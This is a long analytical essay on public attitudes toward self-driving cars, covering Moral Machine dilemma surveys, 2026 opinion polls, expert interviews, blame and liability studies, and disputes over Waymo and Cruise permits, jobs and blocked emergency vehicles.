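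A visitor's country was associated with larger differences than the visitor's own age or income. This makes it unlikely, for example, that unequal countries' preference for sparing high-status people arose just because their visitors were richer. The finding doesn't refute the explanation from individualism, because the website did not ask visitors whether they held individualistic values.

Countries may also differ less on questions that matter more to engineers. For instance, people in all eight countries gave similar answers to Krügel and Uhl's questions about risk. Preferences for women and for people of high status vary a lot between clusters, but most of Bigman and Gray's British and American participants gave up these preferences when they could choose equal treatment. It is not known whether people in Southern countries would do the same.

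### Wanting the car at all

Groups within a country disagree much more about whether they want self-driving cars than about whom the cars should spare. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 US adult citizens from 1 to 5 May, asked how enthusiastic people were about the development of the cars. Among adults under 30, 47 percent were very or somewhat enthusiastic, compared with 16 percent of those aged 65 and over. The figure was 38 percent for men and 25 percent for women. It was 44 percent for people with family incomes of at least $100,000 and 26 percent for those with family incomes under $50,000. Party allegiance made little difference, with 31 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans enthusiastic. In the Moral Machine, respondents' age, gender and income hardly affected their choices about whom to spare.

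Four other polls from 2026 used large samples. YouGov (2026) surveyed 5,168 British adults on 29 January. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents from 20 February to 10 May. YouGov also surveyed 1,053 Londoners from 12 to 19 June for the Greater London Authority (GLA), which published the results in *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026).

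| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain | Should "fully driverless cars" be allowed on British roads? | 20% yes, 62% no, 18% don't know |
| Bishop, US | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 7% extremely or very, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* | How safe from crashes are driverless vehicles such as Waymo's? | 9% safe |
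| YouGov, US | Do you support "allowing driverless taxis to operate in your city or town"? | 31% support, 51% oppose |
| GLA, London | Do you support, in principle, "the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London"? | 29% support, 42% oppose |

Every sample leans against the cars, but the percentages are hard to compare. Opposition looks much lower in London than in Britain as a whole, partly because the Londoners could answer that they neither supported nor opposed the cars. The British respondents had to answer yes or no, and were told that there would be no human driver on board. That detail matters to people. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that residents would let the robotaxi company Waymo test its vehicles, but only with a human behind the wheel.

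There is little sign in Britain that people would accept self-driving cars for others but not use them themselves. In the same YouGov (2026) sample, 23 percent were willing to be passengers if the cars were allowed, about as many as would allow them.

The trend in the United States is not clear either. Broderick (2026) reported on 1 October, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, although many are not ready to give up the wheel completely. Gallup found that more Americans expect driverless cars to be common within five years than in 2018, but fewer think the cars are safe, and the share who want to own one has not grown. Both findings can be right, since someone may be happy to ride in a robotaxi without wanting to own a self-driving car.

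Countries also differ in how far they accept self-driving cars, but these differences don't match the Moral Machine's clusters. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found Britons the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars. In an older international YouGov survey, 17 percent of people in both Britain and France looked forward to buying a self-driving car, though the two countries belong to different moral clusters. The figures were 51 percent in China, 58 percent in India and 61 percent in Mexico, but the Indian and Mexican samples were urban.

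British wariness may have more to do with work than with driving. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons fear job losses most. In a 2025 survey about AI in general, YouGov had found Britons the most pessimistic about job security, with a net score of −56, while Italians and Spaniards were slightly positive.

### Where expectations might come from

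One proposed reason why expectations differ is the role people imagine for themselves. An earlier experiment showed that this role strongly affects which action people prefer in dilemma cases. It seems to matter less for general unease. In YouGov's American poll, 61 percent said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, 62 percent as a pedestrian in a city with such cars, and 58 percent as a driver there.

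The difference between passengers and pedestrians is clearer when driverless cars are compared with ordinary traffic. Some 81 percent of people feel safe as a passenger when a person drives, but only 29 percent would feel safe without a human driver, a drop of 52 points. For pedestrians, the figure falls from 65 to 27 percent, or 38 points. Pedestrians already feel exposed to cars, so they may have less confidence to lose. Awad and colleagues note that their earlier work, which studied only Americans, found that imagining oneself as a victim's parent or spouse had no strong effect on moral preferences.

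The most striking difference is between people who have ridden in a driverless car and people who have not. Bishop reports that among the 5 percent of Americans who have, 40 percent would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5 percent of those who have not. But people who are already comfortable with the cars are also more likely to take a ride. The figures imply that about 30 percent of people who are extremely or very comfortable have ridden in one, compared with about 3 percent of everybody else. That difference in who takes rides could produce the whole gap in comfort, even if no ride changed anyone's mind.

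The attitudes of people who share streets with the cars are better evidence, because most residents don't choose whether a robotaxi company comes to their city. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, reports that people in cities where Waymo operates are more likely to accept self-driving cars. But the company chooses where to operate, and it may prefer cities that are already friendly to technology. According to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), a campaign group's poll of three Texas cities found that 36 percent of respondents in Austin considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25 percent in Dallas and 22 percent in Houston. Surveys of the same residents before and after the cars arrive would be much more informative.

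Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues ran three experiments using written or illustrated traffic situations in which a self-driving car or a human driver might bend a rule, such as by straddling a solid line to let an ambulance pass. Seeing what a self-driving car did could raise or lower people's general acceptance, depending on how the manoeuvre turned out, so we shouldn't assume that experience will win people over.

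Distrust of the companies probably also explains some of the differences. In GLA's survey, only 17 percent of Londoners would trust robotaxi companies to collect and analyse their personal data. Mass Transit, reporting on a San Francisco Chronicle poll, quotes the consultant Brad Templeton, who guesses that progressives oppose the cars because they generally mistrust corporations. Distrust may also lead people to want supervision rather than a ban. In the Texas poll, at least 80 percent in each city wanted companies to report all collisions to the government, and YouGov found that 71 percent of Americans want more regulation of driverless cars.

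People also differ in what they stand to lose. ABC 10 News describes a University of California San Diego study that links Americans' willingness to accept driverless cars to their fears of job loss and income inequality. People with more education and higher incomes were more willing. They may worry less because a robotaxi is unlikely to take their job. But they also tend to know more about the technology, which could explain their willingness too.

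The Los Angeles survey shows how exposure to a particular danger can make people see driverless cars more favourably. Among women, 21 percent rated driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 percent for services like Uber and Lyft, where a stranger drives. For all respondents, the figures were 23 and 17 percent. Women were less confident than men about both kinds of ride, but saw a bigger advantage in having no driver. On safety from crashes, respondents rated driverless vehicles the lowest of all means of transport.

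Local driving customs probably shape expectations too. People in countries with weaker rule of law are more lenient towards jaywalkers, and Awad and colleagues suspect this is because they are used to seeing rules broken. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which passengers were more comfortable when a car drove in a familiar style. But people may be less forgiving of a car that copies local habits than of local drivers. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre.

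News of crashes is the hardest influence to measure. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and Zhang and colleagues argue that heavy coverage of rare incidents makes the cars seem more dangerous than they are. This is plausible, but it applies a general psychological finding and doesn't measure the effect of any particular crash. In YouGov's American poll, 34 percent thought widespread driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries and 21 percent thought they would reduce them, yet 38 percent thought the cars had become safer over the past five years and 22 percent thought they had become less safe.

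### Older and disabled people

People who cannot drive, or find it difficult, could gain a great deal from driverless cars, but they may also have more to fear from them. A taxi driver can fold a wheelchair, help someone to the door or notice that a passenger has fallen ill, while a robotaxi has nobody on board to do these things. In YouGov's poll, 49 percent of Americans named the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis.

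GLA found that disabled Londoners worried more than others about how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations, but did not differ significantly in their support for the vehicles or their likelihood of using them. Perhaps their hopes offset their fears, though a survey of about a thousand people includes too few disabled respondents to detect a modest difference. The survey also groups all disabled people together, although a blind passenger and a wheelchair user would want different things from the same car. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes accessibility among the criteria for consenting to robotaxi services.

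Older people are more reluctant to use self-driving cars. TransportXtra reports that 46 percent of British drivers over 65 would "definitely not" ride in one, compared with 16 percent of those aged 25 to 34. These were all drivers, and an older person who has had to give up driving might answer differently. In YouGov's American poll, 73 percent of people aged 65 and over wanted much more regulation, compared with 30 percent of those under 30. A company that hopes to serve older passengers may have to offer them more oversight as well as mobility.

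### The reasons people give

People who tell pollsters why self-driving cars make them uneasy mostly mention the cars' competence and job losses. The GLA let Londoners choose up to three concerns from a list. The most common were the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations (48 percent), road danger (41 percent) and technical failure (39 percent). The absence of a human driver and the newness of the technology followed at 28 percent each, and job losses at 25 percent.

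When Americans could select any number of disadvantages of driverless taxis, job losses and technical malfunctions tied for first place at 59 percent, ahead of difficulty with unexpected situations at 53 percent. Job losses may rank lower in London partly because people who could name only three concerns gave priority to their own safety. Unease about safety may not last, either. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

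Neither list offered dilemma cases as an answer, but the London list had an "other" option, which only 1 percent chose. Some of those who worried about unexpected situations may have had dilemmas in mind, although the phrase more naturally describes a car that freezes or misreads what is happening. Zhang and colleagues describe such a case from Phoenix in 2023, when a Waymo vehicle did not follow a police officer's directions around a parade and brought traffic to a halt.

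A British survey of 1,000 people by the insurance comparison site Quotezone did cover ethical dilemmas. Two thirds of respondents viewed driverless cars negatively, according to The Daily Brit's *Driverless cars are coming in 2026*. GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* gives the reasons: nearly a quarter named safety, 18 percent malfunctions, 17 percent lack of human control, 12 percent hacking, 11 percent insurance and liability, and 10 percent "ethical dilemmas in emergencies". Only cost ranked lower. One commercial survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that dilemmas trouble a minority and are seldom the main reason for unease, though people can still hold firm views about a dilemma when asked.

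### Do experts see it differently?

The people who build and regulate the cars might be expected to judge dilemmas quite differently from the public. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing self-driving cars. In one scenario, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians, about whom the experts at first knew nothing. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can crash and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed details to see what would change the expert's mind, for example by adding people or putting someone on the wrong side of the road.

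The experts most often raised considerations familiar from public surveys. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, and ten to the rules of the road. Some gave practical reasons that no public survey has brought out. Two argued that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so it is safer to steer away from the group. Others thought that if a car were allowed to break one rule, it would soon need an endless list of exceptions. One expert rejected the idea of a "wrong" side of the road because it takes public space away from pedestrians.

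Ten experts thought responsibility mattered, and eight of them would not let the car swerve into a pedestrian, however many people were inside, because the occupants had chosen the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. One applied this even to children, whose parents had put them in the car. Saarinen's small Finnish discussion group had reached much the same view. Bonnefon's respondents, however, wanted cars that protected the occupants when they were asked as customers. Only three experts insisted on protecting the occupant first, and one of them expected manufacturers to do so anyway.

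Some experts were no more egalitarian than the public. Five wanted to consider how good a person was, or how valuable to society, which comes close to the unpopular preference for sparing people of high status. Six avoided the question, and one of these wanted the car to distribute risk rather than choose between two deaths.

These numbers are counts of the people who raised a consideration, so they cannot be used to estimate how common it is among experts. Milford and colleagues also could not rank the considerations, because they tailored the follow-up questions to each person. Most of the experts worked in Western countries. The safest conclusion is that expertise did not produce agreement, and that experts and lay people draw on largely the same moral considerations.

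The two groups may differ more in which problems come to mind. In *Bearing the weight*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) asked 24 experts in Switzerland open questions about the ethics of self-driving cars. Fifteen brought up collisions, though six of these thought such situations too rare to take seriously. Others mentioned liability, privacy, congestion and whether poorer people could afford the cars. Since the interviews were about ethics, the experts had more reason to think of dilemmas than someone answering a poll about robotaxis. Twelve accepted that programmers or designers like themselves would bear some moral responsibility for what the cars do. But many did not want their own moral views to determine how a car moves, and would have preferred a clear and simple ethical framework from outside.

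## Does public acceptance decide whether self-driving cars are deployed?

A robotaxi company needs passengers, other road users who tolerate its cars, a government that permits them, and juries and insurers who do not make every crash ruinous. Public acceptance could matter for each of these, but each depends on acceptance by different people. A taxi service can survive with a small minority of enthusiasts as customers, while a governor may have to worry about the majority, or about one well-organised group of voters.

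Passengers do not seem to be the obstacle to deployment at present. In June 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities (Popa 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). By early September it had opened to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in late October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to state data compiled by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

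All this happened in a country where about seven in ten adults said in a 2026 poll that they would not be comfortable in a driverless car. The two facts are compatible because California has about 39 million people, and less than 1 percent of them could have produced September's record even if nobody took more than one ride a week. Demand does have limits, though. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no passenger, and Hubbard lists a fleet that has outgrown demand as one of several possible reasons.

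Other road users can make a service difficult to run by obstructing or damaging the cars. During the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and according to an analysis Hubbard cites, the protests depressed ridership until September. But the protests were about immigration raids, not how the cars drove.

### Could a law that saves lives in crashes cost lives overall?

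The best-known argument that moral judgements could delay deployment concerns buyers and comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys for the paper between June and November 2015, with a total of 1,928 US residents, who were each paid 25 cents. The table gives the main question and result of each survey. Results not given as percentages are ratings or points out of 100.

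| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | The same, with between 1 and 100 pedestrians to save | 23% approved for one pedestrian, rising to about 76% for larger numbers |
| 259 | How likely would you be to buy the car, imagining a relative on board? | Median 19 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects its passengers |
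| 267 | How many points does a car that kills its passenger to save ten people deserve? | Median 50 for morality, 50 as a car for other people, 33 as a car to buy |
| 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below 50 in every version |
| 393 | Would you buy a self-driving car with such a law, and without one? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

Participants in the survey on legal enforcement were more willing to impose legal requirements on algorithms than on human drivers. But average support for a law that would make cars sacrifice a passenger to save ten people was only about 40 out of 100.

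Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people think everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each person would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, for example by requiring schoolchildren to be vaccinated. But if a rule requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths puts people off buying them, human drivers will go on causing crashes that the cars would have avoided. The extra deaths could outnumber the lives the rule saves.

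A little algebra shows how the argument works. Suppose that self-driving cars, once adopted, prevent a share $r$ of road deaths. A law that makes them minimise deaths in dilemma cases raises the share to $r+s$ but delays adoption by $t$ years. Over a period of $H$ years, the law costs lives on balance if

$$(r+s)(H-t) < rH, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad t > \frac{sH}{r+s}$$

Dilemma cases are rare, so $s$ must be small. As an invented example, if the cars prevent half of all deaths, the law prevents another half a percent, and the period is 20 years, then a delay of about ten weeks would cancel the law's benefit. So the argument is strong if the law causes any noticeable delay and the cars are much safer than human drivers.

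Whether the law would cause a delay is much less certain. The figures 59 and 21 are ratings, not shares of buyers, and the surveys give no way to convert them into lost sales or years of delay. Participants gave these ratings just after picturing their own deaths, and the same people rated the car with and without the law, which encouraged them to contrast the two. A real buyer might never think about the rule. The argument also assumes that people buy self-driving cars, but so far most people who use driverless cars pay for rides in a company's vehicle, so the rule would reduce use only if riders disliked it enough to call a different taxi.

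The surveys also described the sacrifice as certain death. Since respondents in the German survey accepted a slightly higher risk to themselves, a law about how cars distribute risk might meet less resistance. Letting owners choose the setting would avoid forcing one on them, but the social dilemma would remain. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and may not last.

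### How safe do people want the cars to be?

People might also delay deployment by demanding more safety than the cars can offer. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths and injuries. Some were asked about self-driving cars and the others about ordinary cars. Liu and colleagues then fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept.

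Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than the current road risk. Acceptance followed the logarithm of the risk, so each tenfold cut in risk persuades a similar number of additional people. If that holds, no level of safety will persuade everybody at once.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies, with 4,566 participants, on why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver. One reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. The other is that most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are safer than 80 percent of drivers has little reason to want a car that is merely safer than the average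 driver. Both biases proved hard to overcome, and the researchers suggest that advocates of self-driving cars may have been wrong to emphasise safety so much.

A dispute in New York offers a rough comparison with real crashes. In July 2026 a research team at Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. Nessen (2026) reports in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* that the team retracted the study after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. The revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 87 percent fewer with serious injury or death. By these figures, Waymo's cars are about 2.6 times as safe for injury crashes overall and nearly eight times as safe for crashes with serious injury or death.

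So Waymo would pass Liu's test of tolerability for serious crashes, though not for all injuries, and its safety improvement is far less than a hundredfold. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's passengers ride in other cities. But people can only respond to the safety they perceive, and few Los Angeles residents consider driverless vehicles safe from crashes, although Waymo already carries passengers there. After the correction, Schwartz concluded that "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound, but there's still problems."

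Regulators don't have to adopt the safety threshold that people give in surveys. British law, for instance, requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If the public expects more than the law requires, people may not accept the cars even when they are legal.

### Blame and outrage

If juries blame machines more readily than people after a crash, companies will pay more in damages and insurance premiums, and some may decide that the business isn't worth it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people do assign blame this way in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both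 had made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, so legislators should not leave safety standards for shared control to the courts. A federal jury's verdict in Miami in August 2025 partly fits this pattern. The case concerned a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had looked away from the road while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, but it still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

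A robotaxi has no human driver to blame, and people seem to judge it more harshly. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people made allowances for difficult situations but blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers regardless. The study by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier found the same for illegal manoeuvres. *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined crashes that were another driver's fault. When the innocent vehicle was automated, people thought more about what it could have done differently, and held its maker more liable than they held an innocent human driver.

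These results are consistent, because people can blame a careless human who is in the car but hold the company responsible when nobody is driving. But participants in such experiments judge alone from a short description, while a jury hears both sides, gets instructions on the law and deliberates.

People's anger at a crash may also differ from their preferences about whom the car should spare. De Freitas and Cikara (2021), in *Deliberately prejudiced self-driving vehicles elicit the most outrage*, compared reactions to cars that kill indiscriminately with reactions to cars that deliberately kill a member of a particular group. The deliberate choice caused more outrage, even when the indiscriminate car killed a child and the discriminating one killed an elderly person to spare a child. Most people choose to spare the child when they have to choose between the two.

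A company that followed the Moral Machine's ranking could thus cause the scandal it was trying to avoid, which is a good reason not to treat preferences in dilemma cases as forecasts of public reaction. But such a scandal would happen only if people learned that the software had selected its victim. They would not learn this from a news report that a robotaxi had hit a pensioner, and a planner like Geisslinger's, which has no variable for age, could not have selected a victim by age.

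### Can moral judgements predict acceptance?

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They took 100 descriptions of ways to use or treat AI and showed 12 to each person in a representative sample of 589 Americans. Participants ticked whether each one was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it benefited someone, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

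The five qualities predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability among the 100 items. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 percent. For the 40 personal uses, which include "Allowing AI to drive a car without any human onboard", the equation is

$$\text{acceptability} = 3.90 - 1.04R + 2.72B - 1.16D - 1.59U - 0.11A$$

where each letter is the share of participants who ticked the quality: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. For the driverless car the shares were 0.94, 0.35, 0.03, 0.28 and 0.38. The equation gives 3.35, close to the actual rating of 3.43, which is slightly below the neutral point of 4. (Some of this closeness is built in, because the car was one of the 40 items used to fit the equation.)

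Nearly everyone ticked "risky", but the equation gives more weight to benefit. Halving the share of people who see a risk would raise the predicted rating by about 0.5, while doubling the share who see a benefit would raise it by about 0.95, past the neutral point. This weakly supports Shariff's suspicion that advocates talk too much about safety. The support is weak because differences between items do not show what would happen if people changed their minds about one of them. Pilotless passenger planes had almost the same risk score as driverless cars, but their rating was only 1.94.

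The 91.4 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people ticked the qualities and rated the acceptability. Someone who already disliked driverless cars may have ticked "risky" to match. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the ticks of people who found an item acceptable with those of people who did not. The qualities then predicted 46.6 percent of the variation. That is still a lot, but the qualities are predicting another judgement in the same questionnaire, and Eriksson and colleagues leave open how well such judgements predict adoption.

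None of the five qualities concerns whom a car should spare. A respondent could rate the driverless car without imagining a dilemma, and the ratings would still be moral judgements that bear on acceptance.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, is the clearest case of a robotaxi company losing its place on the road. A state commission had only recently allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco when, on 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car failed to detect that she was trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

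California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the department's power to act immediately against "an unreasonable risk to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* quotes one of the formal grounds, that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". KQED reported that the department also objected that Cruise had not disclosed full details of the collision.

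Concealment became a large part of the case. Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, omitted the dragging, and the agency later fined the company $1.5 million. In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted providing a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

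Cruise's conduct explains the loss of its permits better than public opinion does. A general dislike of driverless cars cannot explain the loss, because Waymo was running them in the same city and kept its permits. Cruise was already unpopular with some people in the city, and Hull and Welch (2023) mention a string of earlier accidents involving fire trucks. Both may have made officials readier to act.

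The car carried out a manoeuvre that is usually sensible after a collision, without detecting that someone was underneath. It did not choose between two people, so no preference from the Moral Machine was at issue either. The case fits a fear that respondents to the 2026 polls often mentioned, that a car will not cope with the unexpected. Participants in Eriksson's survey saw almost no dishonesty in letting AI drive a car, which is a reasonable answer to a question about the technology, but they could not have known how a particular company would report a crash.

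### Blocked emergency vehicles

In 2026, many complaints were about self-driving cars obstructing police, firefighters and ambulances. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that by July NHTSA had identified a pattern of such incidents and was demanding a solution from manufacturers. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, even though the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving.

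A local objection can achieve little when the state makes the decision, as happened in San Diego. A state commission approved Waymo's expansion into the city in mid-August, and the company opened its service to the public in early September. On 14 September the city council unanimously urged state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Blocked emergency crews had been in the news for months (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). Six weeks after the vote, Waymo was adding territory in five areas, including San Diego.

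The complaints did affect the terms on which the cars operate. California decided to penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The objection behind the rule is moral in a broad sense, because the person waiting for the ambulance bears the risk. Zhang's ambulance scene is probably the closest experimental evidence on this objection, which is unrelated to the Moral Machine's nine attributes.

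### Drivers' jobs

Where politicians blocked or delayed robotaxis in 2026, the dispute was often about jobs. In January, New York governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxi trials across the state outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan after an outcry. Waymo still could not operate in the city in June, which Popa attributes to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions.

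The same happened in Massachusetts that spring. The governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision after labour groups objected (Wilkins 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe). One of these groups, the App Drivers Union, represents more than 70,000 gig workers, about 1 percent of the state's population. A group that small would have little effect on an opinion poll, but the consultant Mark Fagan calls unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

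The Minneapolis city council passed rules that would have required a human safety monitor in every robotaxi. Supporters said the rules would protect thousands of jobs, and one council member also cited physical dangers. Mayor Jacob Frey called the rules a back-door ban and vetoed them. On 15 October, seven council members voted to override the veto, two fewer than needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The override threshold, not a shift in public opinion, settled the matter for now. Waymo has tested its cars in the city with people behind the wheel since last winter but has not begun carrying customers.

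Ordinary polls, in which many people named job losses as a disadvantage, were a much better guide to these disputes than dilemma surveys were. Opponents did not argue in any of these cases about whether a car should spare the young or protect its passengers, but that may be only because no widely reported crash has raised the question. The disputes of 2026 therefore do not refute Awad's warning about a single notorious crash.

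### Does acceptance follow experience?

Many people in the industry would say that we can learn little from early surveys, because people get used to a technology once they can try it. Participants in the 2015 surveys were imagining a product that almost none of them had seen. The growth in Waymo's ridership and Eriksson's results both fit this view. For personal uses of AI, people with more experience of a particular use typically found it more acceptable, with a median correlation of 0.34. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people use what they find acceptable, and using it makes them find it more acceptable.

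The correlation might arise only because people are more likely to use technologies they already like, such as robotaxis. Uses of AI by organisations are a better test of whether experience increases acceptance, because people often encounter them without having chosen to. The median correlation for these uses was 0.21, which is weaker but still positive. The results for driverless cars provide little evidence about the effect of experience, because participants' average experience with them was only 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5.

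Experience can also create objections. Before robotaxis arrived, hardly anyone would have worried about one blocking a fire engine. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the previous quarter, although its cars drove 18 percent more miles. Yet Hubbard notes that complaints increased. A smooth, popular robotaxi service is also worse for taxi drivers than a clumsy one, so experience might win over passengers while strengthening taxi drivers' opposition.

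If acceptance follows experience, it also depends on someone allowing the cars to operate. San Diego got robotaxis before its council had asked for a say, and residents can now judge the service for themselves, which people in Boston can't do at home. If early opposition keeps robotaxis out of a place, its residents may stay wary because they never get the experience that might have changed their minds. A survey that recorded their wariness will then look like an accurate forecast.

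## Does public approval show that a decision is right?

Suppose a robotaxi company publishes its rule for unavoidable crashes, and nine in ten people approve of it. The company can probably expect few protests, but it is less clear that their approval shows the rule is right. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about this since the Moral Machine's results appeared, and part of the argument is based on a misreading.

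In the article that reported the results, Awad and colleagues wrote that even if ethicists all agreed on how self-driving cars should handle dilemmas, their work would be "useless" if the public rejected the answer and kept its old cars. This is a claim about whether the public will accept a decision, not about whether the decision is right. A vaccine that nobody will take is useless in the same sense, but it may still be an excellent vaccine. Awad and colleagues add that the public's preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They also warn that regulators who give children no special protection will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills a child. Regulators can prepare for that backlash without agreeing with the protesters.

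Calling the ethicists' work "useless" is too strong, even as a claim about acceptance. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that if people are reluctant to buy a more ethical car, a government can offer them incentives or even compel them. Compulsion might slow adoption, as Bonnefon's social dilemma suggests, but that would be a drawback of applying the ethicists' work and would not make it useless.

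In 2020 Awad and colleagues said more explicitly that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle ethical trade-offs. They see two uses for the public's preferences. Experts who reject a popular preference will know what objections to expect, and experts who cannot agree can use the public's preference as a tie-breaker. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the website's creators add that nobody should hand the preferences straight to engineers to code into cars. A survey can warn experts about objections if it predicts how people will react, but using public opinion to break a tie assumes that it has some moral or democratic weight.

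Awad and colleagues end their 2018 article by welcoming the chance for a whole community to settle its views of right and wrong, and then to build machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". This goes beyond a forecast, and a critic could fairly read it as a proposal to let survey results determine what is moral.

### Harris's objection

John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), reads the project in this more ambitious way, as a four-step argument. In his reconstruction, the researchers first find out what the public prefers. They then present these preferences as both popular and the best solutions to the dilemmas. Next, they take the public's agreement as a moral licence. Finally, this licence is taken to allow programming cars to kill people outside in order to save the car and its occupants. Harris thinks the project fails at every step.

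The last step does not fit the data, since visitors to the website slightly preferred sparing pedestrians to sparing passengers. The more serious problem is inferring that a decision is morally permissible because people agree with it. Paulo and colleagues quote Harris, who compares this to trying to settle whether the world is flat by finding out which answer people would prefer.

The comparison is a little unfair, because visitors to the website said what they thought a car should do, not what they would like the answer to be. Asking them was more like asking people what shape they think the world is. But their answers would still be good evidence only if they had some way of knowing what a car should do, and Harris doubts that they did. Harris thinks public morality developed slowly and often painfully out of history, literature and personal experience, whereas the website collected preferences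 "given instantly and thoughtlessly, as if playing a computer game".

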